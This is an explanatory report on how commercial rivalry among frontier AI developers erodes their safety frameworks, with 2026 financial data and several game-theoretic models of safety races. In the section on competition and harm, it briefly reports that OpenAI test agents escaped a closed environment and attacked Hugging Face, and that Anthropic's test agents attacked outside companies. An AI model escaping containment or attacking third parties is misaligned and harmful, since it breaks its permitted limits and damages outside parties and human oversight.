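# How competition and the need for revenue weaken safety rules among AI developers

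## AI developers, their revenue and the rules they follow

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful of companies do this, and because few laws bind them, they have mostly written their own rules on what to test for and when to hold a model back. They compete hard with one another and need enormous amounts of money. Since at least 2019, researchers have argued that such competition could push developers to break, loosen or avoid safety rules. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI each agreed that development needed to slow. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

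### Who competes, and for what

The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; Meta; and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Moonshot, a Chinese rival that makes the Kimi models, publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Agence France-Presse cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Amodei wrote in late 2026 that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI averages over open models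 from any country while Amodei gives an upper limit. Amodei also has an interest in the answer. Both estimates suggest that a lead usually lasts less than a year.

Customers can switch between AI developers. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue, and many customers have no long-term contract, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). On Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

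The same companies draw on the same investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta was seeking up to $95 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

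Competition for the technical lead can influence what developers research. OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. Competition for staff, by contrast, can encourage caution. In the same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. A developer that wants to keep such people has a reason to take safety seriously.

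### Why the business creates haste

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, gives an unusually full view of a frontier developer's accounts. The Anthropic figures below come from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and from two reports on the amended prospectus, one in Financial Express and the other Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Its annual figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and its quarterly figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on press reports of an investor presentation.

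| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $0.39bn | −$2.98bn | $3.7bn | – |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | −$8.06bn | $13.07bn | about −$21bn |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56bn | +$0.97bn | about $6.7bn | −$10.1bn |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96bn | −$0.57bn | about $10bn | −$10.9bn |

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from a reported rise of around 50% to $10 billion. US securities rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for shorter periods, so Anthropic's 2026 quarters are probably unaudited. OpenAI has not published any accounts to support its figures. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 looks far worse than its operating result, but $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge, which arose because notes that convert into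 Anthropic shares gained value as the company did.

The haste starts with computing power, because a developer must book much of its capacity years before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* explained. By the time of its amended prospectus, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, but Agence France-Presse put the firm commitments at no less than $417 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted from the prospectus that customers mostly pay by use while many of the costs are fixed. Those costs therefore don't fall in a slow quarter. Waiting to see how much capacity customers need is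 expensive too. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals.

A developer's lead is also short-lived. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and stalled after GPT-6.2, which users received less warmly. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, in the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Annualised revenue is OpenAI's own unaudited measure, which adds active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. OpenAI has about $750 billion of computing commitments. Prices fall quickly too. The investment research company Morningstar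 calculates that the cost of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026.

New models protect a developer's revenue from competition for a while. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure probably overstates the revenue a delay would cost, because many customers who moved to a new Claude model would have kept paying for the old one if nothing better had existed. But a rival usually has a better model or will soon release one.

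Monetisation pressure, the influence on decisions that comes from needing revenue, investment or a higher share price, is stronger for some AI developers than for others. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising, while Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from its AI tools. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is about to run out of money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before its offering, and OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Anthropic also has some legal room to put safety ahead of profit, though how far a company uses such room is an empirical question. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),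 and its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

### Four kinds of rule

The rules that might restrain a developer differ most in who can punish a breach.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer, and any outsiders it invites | Reputation, and perhaps staff or customers |
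| Joint voluntary commitment | Several developers, sometimes with a government | Usually journalists and researchers, working from public evidence | Reputation, and the trust of the other signatories |
| Technical standard | A standards body, often with industry engineers | Independent certifiers, or customers | A certificate, or buyers who insist on the standard |
| Law | A legislature, with detail from regulators | Regulators and courts | Fines, orders or exclusion from a market |

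A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. Outsiders can examine a company's internal workings only with its permission. In autumn 2026, Anthropic invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to review internal data and interview staff. Altman and Amodei had pledged in September to give outside evaluators early access to their systems. That pledge was a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law compels the developer to keep. The safety campaigner Max Tegmark responded by urging the companies to make their commitments legally binding.

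Companies may follow a technical standard without a law if ignoring it would hurt their own business. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of USB connectors, where a manufacturer that ignores the standard makes a plug that fits almost nothing. Skipping a safety test carries no such built-in penalty, since the model may work just as well for the customer. A law can create a penalty by keeping products that do not comply out of a market. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a maker that complied had little to fear from one that did not.

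A law can combine these kinds of rules. For example, a publish-and-follow law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer decides most of what the framework says, and the regulator enforces it.

### Broken, rewritten or never adopted

A developer can break a rule, for instance by releasing a model before it has finished the tests that its framework promises. It can also change the rule and then follow the new version, or never adopt the rule at all. An audit that checks conduct against the current rules will detect only the first of these.

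Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had promised to delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it will delay such a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. This is a competitor exception, a clause that lets a developer loosen or suspend a safeguard because of what rivals do. If Anthropic goes ahead because a rival has caught up, it will not be violating its policy.

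Rules that nobody adopted are the hardest to study, because their absence can have many causes. Tegmark told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He may be right, but the Trump administration has also defended light regulation as a way to stay ahead of China.

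A developer can also keep its own rule and change little, because a competitor can supply the customer instead. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics replied that its agreement left broad room for military use. The refusal did not hurt Anthropic in every market, since its app reached the top of Apple's download charts within days.

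### The collective-action problem in numbers

In a collective-action problem, everyone would gain if all showed restraint, but each party gains by not doing so. OpenAI applied the idea to AI in 2019, arguing that each company might prefer to compete with safe systems but believe that doing so would let a competitor reach the market first.

Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100. (The numbers are invented.) Each can pace, holding capability back so that safety work can keep up, or race, developing at full speed. If both make the same choice, each sells 50. If only one races, it takes 20 of the other's sales. Each developer that races also raises the chance of an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry, and this added risk costs A and B 10 each on average. The table gives A's result first.

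| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A paces | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| A races | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

If B paces, A gets 50 by pacing and 60 by racing. If B races, A gets 20 by pacing and 30 by racing. A therefore gets 10 more by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 30, when each would have got 50 if both had paced. Neither can do better by changing only its own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

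Racing pays here because the sales a racer takes (20) exceed the accident cost it bears (10). Companies would pace instead if racing carried a fine of more than 10, if the accident cost they bore were above 20, or if customers were so loyal that fewer than 10 of the sales moved. OpenAI's 2019 list of conditions that favour cooperation includes versions of these as "low advantage" and "shared downside". It also includes trust, which helps where a company prefers to pace as long as its rival does. Trust makes no difference in this example because A would race even if it were certain that B would pace. The table leaves out harm to the public, and both companies would still race even if an accident cost outsiders 500.

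Anthropic's stated position looks much like A's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's later decision to delay training a new model by at least six weeks, without waiting for rivals, fits the example less well.

### From competition to harm

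The claim that competition makes AI more dangerous depends on three causal steps. Competition puts developers under pressure, the pressure changes a rule or a company's conduct, and the change leads to greater harm. Each step needs its own evidence, and showing that competitive pressure and greater harm occurred together is not enough.

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a supposedly closed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was heading for a public offering at the time. Anthropic then disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outside companies after it and a testing partner accidentally left the agents connected to the internet. These incidents happened during intense rivalry, but the timing does not establish that either company skipped a check to save time. A developer with no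 rivals could also misconfigure a test. The models had also become more capable, which could have made such incidents more likely under unchanged rules.

Every frontier developer competes, so there is no comparison group that would settle whether competition weakens safety rules. Motives are also hard to judge, because a company that wants to loosen a rule for its own convenience can blame its rivals, and some sceptics suspect that companies make some decisions for financial reasons and present them as caution. Cause and effect also run in the other direction, since the incidents of that summer helped prompt the September calls to slow down.

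Changes to the safety rules are easier to document, because companies publish successive versions of their frameworks and sometimes explain the changes. The evidence that looser rules lead to more harm is the weakest. This is partly because a company may loosen a rule without acting less safely, and partly because the catastrophes that the frameworks chiefly address are rare or have never happened, so there is no accident rate to compare before and after a rule change.

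## How rivalry lowers safety in models of a single race

The example of developers A and B gave each company only two options, to race or to pace. Researchers have also built models in which a developer chooses how much safety to give up. The amount depends on how many rivals it has, what the developers know about one another and how much worse it is to come second. Most of these models cover a single race for one prize.

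### A race between n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later papers build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

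Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, and µ determines how much that helps the team win. When µ is 10, the extra point seldom makes up for a lack of skill, but when µ is 0.1, it is enough to beat any rival that keeps most of its precautions.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity in this sense need not involve dislike between companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests that a company might prefer a rival's win to a disaster because coming first may not be much of an advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the company depends on.

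If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams are all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this lack of knowledge was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

To find that s, consider a team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length µ, so a head start of ε changes the result in about ε/µ of races, however many rivals there are. Winning a race that a rival would otherwise have won is worth se to the team, because the project succeeds with probability s and a success of its own is worth e more than a rival's. The gain from the cut is therefore εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one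 time in n, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, teams simply choose full safety.

With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the probability is 80%. With more teams, each has less to lose by cutting corners, because a team that wins only one race in five will seldom be the one whose recklessness causes the disaster. The reward for cutting corners doesn't increase. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster to 0% for two teams and 60% for five.

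Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower safety.

### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster at µ = 1:

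| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams don't know their own capability. A team that knows it is weak expects to win only rarely, so it has little to lose from extra risk and cuts its precautions deeply. Stronger teams then cut theirs to stay ahead. With two teams and e = 1, each team that knows its capability chooses a safety level equal to half of it. Even the strongest possible team therefore chooses only 0.5, the level every team would choose without that knowledge.

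When every team has full information, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At e = 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.2, because the runner-up would have to drop all its precautions to overtake, and a win that always ends in disaster is worth nothing. If the two teams are almost level, the leader can take hardly any precautions without being overtaken. At e = 0.5, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2 to overtake, and it values a 0.2 chance of its own success no more than a 0.4 chance of the leader's success.

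Frontier developers publish test scores for their models, so they are closer to knowing everything about each other's capabilities than to knowing nothing. The argument for secrecy depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model of two competing states, luck also affects the result, and "decisiveness" is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Revealing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Overall, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the model unless the race is highly decisive. AI research involves a good deal of luck, so the case for secrecy looks weak.

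### Whether more developers mean more danger

Extra teams can also lower the risk of disaster in the Armstrong model when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the formula gives a 3% probability of disaster with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

In a newer model, risk rises with the number of firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows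 the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Because the total is fixed, the added danger comes from dividing resources among more firms, not from any extra money or computing power that new firms bring.

A year earlier, one of the three authors, Polborn (2025), had reached a different answer in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. That model assumes that every competitor ends up with a product and that the least careful competitor sets the risk for all. A single developer is safest. On Polborn's account, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone less reckless because a slightly less safe product is then less likely to change who wins. The benefit of loosening safety is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors.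 This factor falls from 0.25 for two competitors to 0.16 for five.

Polborn's result also depends on the stakes. His equilibrium condition implies that three competitors are worse than two if the most reckless one values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

In theory, the effect of going from one developer to two is fairly clear, but the effect of going from two to five is much less clear. This uncertainty matters for proposals to consolidate the industry, because merging five developers into two would reduce the danger in the 2026 model but could increase it in Polborn's earlier one.

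### Racing at an expected loss

Companies in these models may race even when they expect to lose by it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each firm puts so much of its effort into speed that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it competes, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

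The same critical number determines whether giving each firm more resources improves safety. More resources always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, they may also improve safety where there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its work on capability. In a crowded industry, they make catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with only two or three developers, even if it would improve safety in one with ten.

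Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, reaches a similar result with only two players. The cause here is the fear that a rival will deploy first. Suppose AGI is worth V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

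Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy first: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. As an invented example, let V = 20, I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy first | Advantage of going first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
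| 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 |
| 1,000 | −194 | −200 | 6 |

Both players would get 0 if neither deployed, yet each prefers to go first. With these numbers, going first beats coming second once V is above 12.5. With the less severe catastrophe, deployment has a positive expected value only once V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse widens the region by raising its upper threshold to 262.5, but doesn't change either player's preference for going first.

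A company that believes it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and the rival's with probability 0.7, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × D, where D is the harm from a catastrophe. That is 10 at the lower value of D and 100 at the higher one. The companies most worried about catastrophe would then be the most eager to win. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Musk.

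The weak point in Tan's model is the assumption that a player must either go first or watch a rival go first. If holding back would lead the rival to hold back too, the player should compare going first (−14) with both waiting (0), and wait. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. But a race under way can still slow down if each competitor can see what the other is doing. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would remove the pressure to go first for as long as a rival is clearly unable to deploy. The pressure would return near the end, when a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

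### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

So far, the AI market doesn't look like a race with a single winner. Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues, and technical leads don't last long. When second place is valuable, enmity is low in the Armstrong model and S is high in Tan's. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the second player gets 40% of the prize at the lower catastrophe cost, or about 49% at the higher one.

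Tan would answer that current revenue is the wrong measure, because he expects the first owner of AGI to dominate all its rivals economically and militarily. His argument depends heavily on this forecast, since a player that could comfortably accept second place would have little reason to deploy at a loss.

The models also assume that safety always slows a team down, and their results depend heavily on how much. Suppose each unit of safety took half a point off a team's score in the Armstrong model, instead of a full point. Cutting safety would then gain half as much, and the equilibrium level of safety would double. Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 would choose full safety, and the probability of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. Some safety work probably sets a developer back only a little, because customers also want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, but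 holding back a finished model for several weeks of testing sets it back more.

Tan's catastrophe term cancels only if a company would suffer as much from a rival's disaster as from its own. This may be true of human extinction, but it is much less true of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where the company responsible can expect most of the legal claims and lost customers. Such costs deter unsafe deployment. In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on the player that deploys an unsafe system raises the point at which going first is worthwhile, and a penalty of 2D would raise it to the level that is best for both players combined. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, so liability is most useful for disasters that society survives.

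*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch now or test first and launch later. A firm that launches early wins a larger market share. If its product proves unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and can withdraw the product. A strong first-mover advantage can still cause a race to the bottom. But the two firms' systems are similar and probably share flaws, so each firm can also learn from the other's launch. They may then launch too little at first, each hoping that the other will take the risk.

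Choi and his co-authors find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, competition first causes premature launches, then too few early launches, and finally makes no difference because neither firm would launch early anyway. Higher risk restrains firms in this model, unlike in Tan's, because a firm that waits avoids the liability.

Companies that expect to compete again can also respond to what a rival did last time. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes a model in which firms that trust each other little always race to ruin, while firms with more trust may stop at once.

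### Ord's objection

In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up in an equilibrium with very low safety. According to the article's AI-generated abstract, he reasons that they all have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing on one enforceable part of the problem, like publishing their safety research.

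In the Armstrong model with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If the teams instead tossed a coin and the winner went ahead alone with full precautions, each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5, so both should accept such a deal.

The team that loses the toss gets nothing if it keeps its word. If it secretly re-enters the race while the other team continues at full safety, its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, which gives it a two-in-three chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 0.54. The other team can foresee this, so it has a reason to cut its own precautions in advance. Ord is right that companies have good reason to look for a way out of a low-safety equilibrium, but that doesn't make such an equilibrium unlikely, because the way out, unlike the race, has to be enforced.

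The 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors gives Ord some support. In the model, if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But rivals have little reason to rely on a safety framework as such a commitment if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest. It denies that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a game like the one between A and B. It argues that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a company could pace itself without an agreement.

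How much a company gains from caution depends on whether one more racer adds to the danger. In Tan's model, the game ends with the first deployment, so a company that holds back does not prevent any harm. If several companies deploy powerful systems and each system could cause a disaster, a company that holds back removes part of the risk and so has more reason to be cautious. That incentive may still be too weak. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because safety is then a public good and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

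Ord's suggestion to publish safety research looks more practical than drawing lots. Rivals can easily see whether a company has published, and useful research could make precautions easier for everyone. A company might still hold back results that also improve its products, and an agreement to publish would not stop anyone from skipping a test to launch sooner.

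## When restraint can last in models of continuing rivalry

Markets, liability law and regulation give companies in most industries reasons to make safe products, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts make companies pay for injuries, and regulators can impose fines. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible reason, according to the paper, is that these pressures make an unsafe drug too costly for the company that sells it.

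The same pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and often developers and regulators can't either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. A developer can also move to another country to escape a strict regulator. If progress came in a sudden leap, one company could gain a huge advantage before customers or courts could react.

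Askell and her co-authors limit their argument to cases where moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they accept that latecomers often do better. They also point out that AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. A continuing rivalry still rewards speed, but it also lets each company respond to what the others do.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In the earlier example of developers A and B, A did better by racing whatever B did, so trust made no difference. Suppose now that customers pay less to a developer that races while its rival paces, which costs the lone racer 15. A gets 50 if both pace, 45 if only A races, 20 if only B races and 30 if both race. A's best choice now depends on B. If p is the probability that B will pace, A should pace when

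50p + 20(1 − p) > 45p + 30(1 − p)

which is true when p is above two-thirds. Askell and colleagues use the general form of this inequality to identify five conditions that favour cooperation. The table applies them to the invented numbers.

| Condition | Change in the example | How likely B must be to pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | A becomes more confident that B will pace | Still 67%, but A is more likely to believe it |
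| Shared upside | Both pacing pays 55 instead of 50 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Pacing alone pays 25 instead of 20 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays 40 instead of 45 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both racing pays 25 instead of 30 | 50% |

Trust can build on itself, because a company that openly relies on a rival gives the rival a reason to do the same. It can also unravel this way. Repeated dealings encourage restraint, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. The paper acknowledges that real conduct is less clear-cut, because a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

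### When unsafe conduct spreads

A developer may also copy whatever seems to work for others. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model this in *To regulate or not*, where a population of developers compete in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. A third type starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. Each round brings some revenue, and the first developer to finish wins a large prize.

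When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the revenue. Two safe developers each win half the time. Two unsafe developers also each win half the time, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p_r. Safe conduct is therefore better for both when 1 > s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

It takes a higher risk to make safe conduct spread. Imitation favours the type that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer wins half the prizes against safe rivals and none against unsafe ones. An unsafe developer wins all of them against safe rivals and half against unsafe ones, so it collects three times as many prizes, s times as fast. Safe conduct spreads only if 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

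p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is above 78%, developers learn to be safe without a regulator. Between 33% and 78%, all would do better if all were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33%, unsafe development gives the highest payoff even when everyone does it, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would lower welfare. But welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff. If a disaster also hurt the public, regulation could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

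Safe and conditionally safe developers do much better when the prize is so distant that current revenue matters more. Regulators can then deter unsafe conduct by detecting it, because a developer they catch loses that round's revenue. The paper also recommends encouraging risk-taking in some long races where disaster is unlikely. This advice depends partly on a questionable detail in the payoff table, where a conditionally safe developer that has switched to unsafe work bears no risk of disaster. That makes the conditional strategy look better than it should.

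Competition among frontier developers has features of both kinds of race. They already earn billions, which should make them want to protect that revenue, but some of their leaders expect AGI to arrive soon and be worth far more. Those expectations could affect how the developers behave even if they turn out to be wrong.

Detection is useful only if the people responsible for it have a reason to do it well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the model to private regulators, which governments license and AI companies must hire. Good detection is expensive, but if it is good enough, companies switch from unsafe to safe development. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch undermines this, because a regulator that deters every company from unsafe development earns no bounties. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe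 conduct they should have found. This scheme can still slow companies needlessly when the risk is low.

Whether weak safety rules make matters worse depends on the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which studies AI providers and the firms that build on their systems, notes that such rules backfire in an earlier model. They do not backfire in its own model, which includes competition among those firms and bargaining between them and the provider.

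### Pacing at a safety threshold

Imitation poorly describes how a few well-informed companies make billion-dollar decisions. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that look ahead and can at any time set their development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past development, so a year at full speed adds 1.

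A safety threshold, meaning the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, advances at a rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is a distance D above the threshold, disaster arrives at the rate

λ(D) = λ0 + φ(D)

where φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not immediately remove the risk, because capability that is already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

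Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

The simplest case is flat risk, where φ is zero and any capability above the threshold is equally dangerous. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. If they pace along it, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without risk. If they race, profits grow at α − β, but the risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Each firm's total expected profit is therefore:

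Pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ0)

Pacing is worth at least as much when

λ0 ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of disaster a year.

This calculation shows only that both firms would gain from joint restraint. Whether each would hold back depends on what it expects the other to do, and Fudenberg and Koh prove separate conditions for that. Under flat risk, their pacing strategy is an equilibrium when λ0 is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same cutoff as in the calculation. Racing in every situation is an equilibrium when λ0 is at most (1 − g)α, which is 0.05 in the example with α = 0.10 and β = 0.06.

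| Risk of disaster a year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 4% | 12.5 | 10.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 8% | 12.5 | 7.1 | Pacing only |

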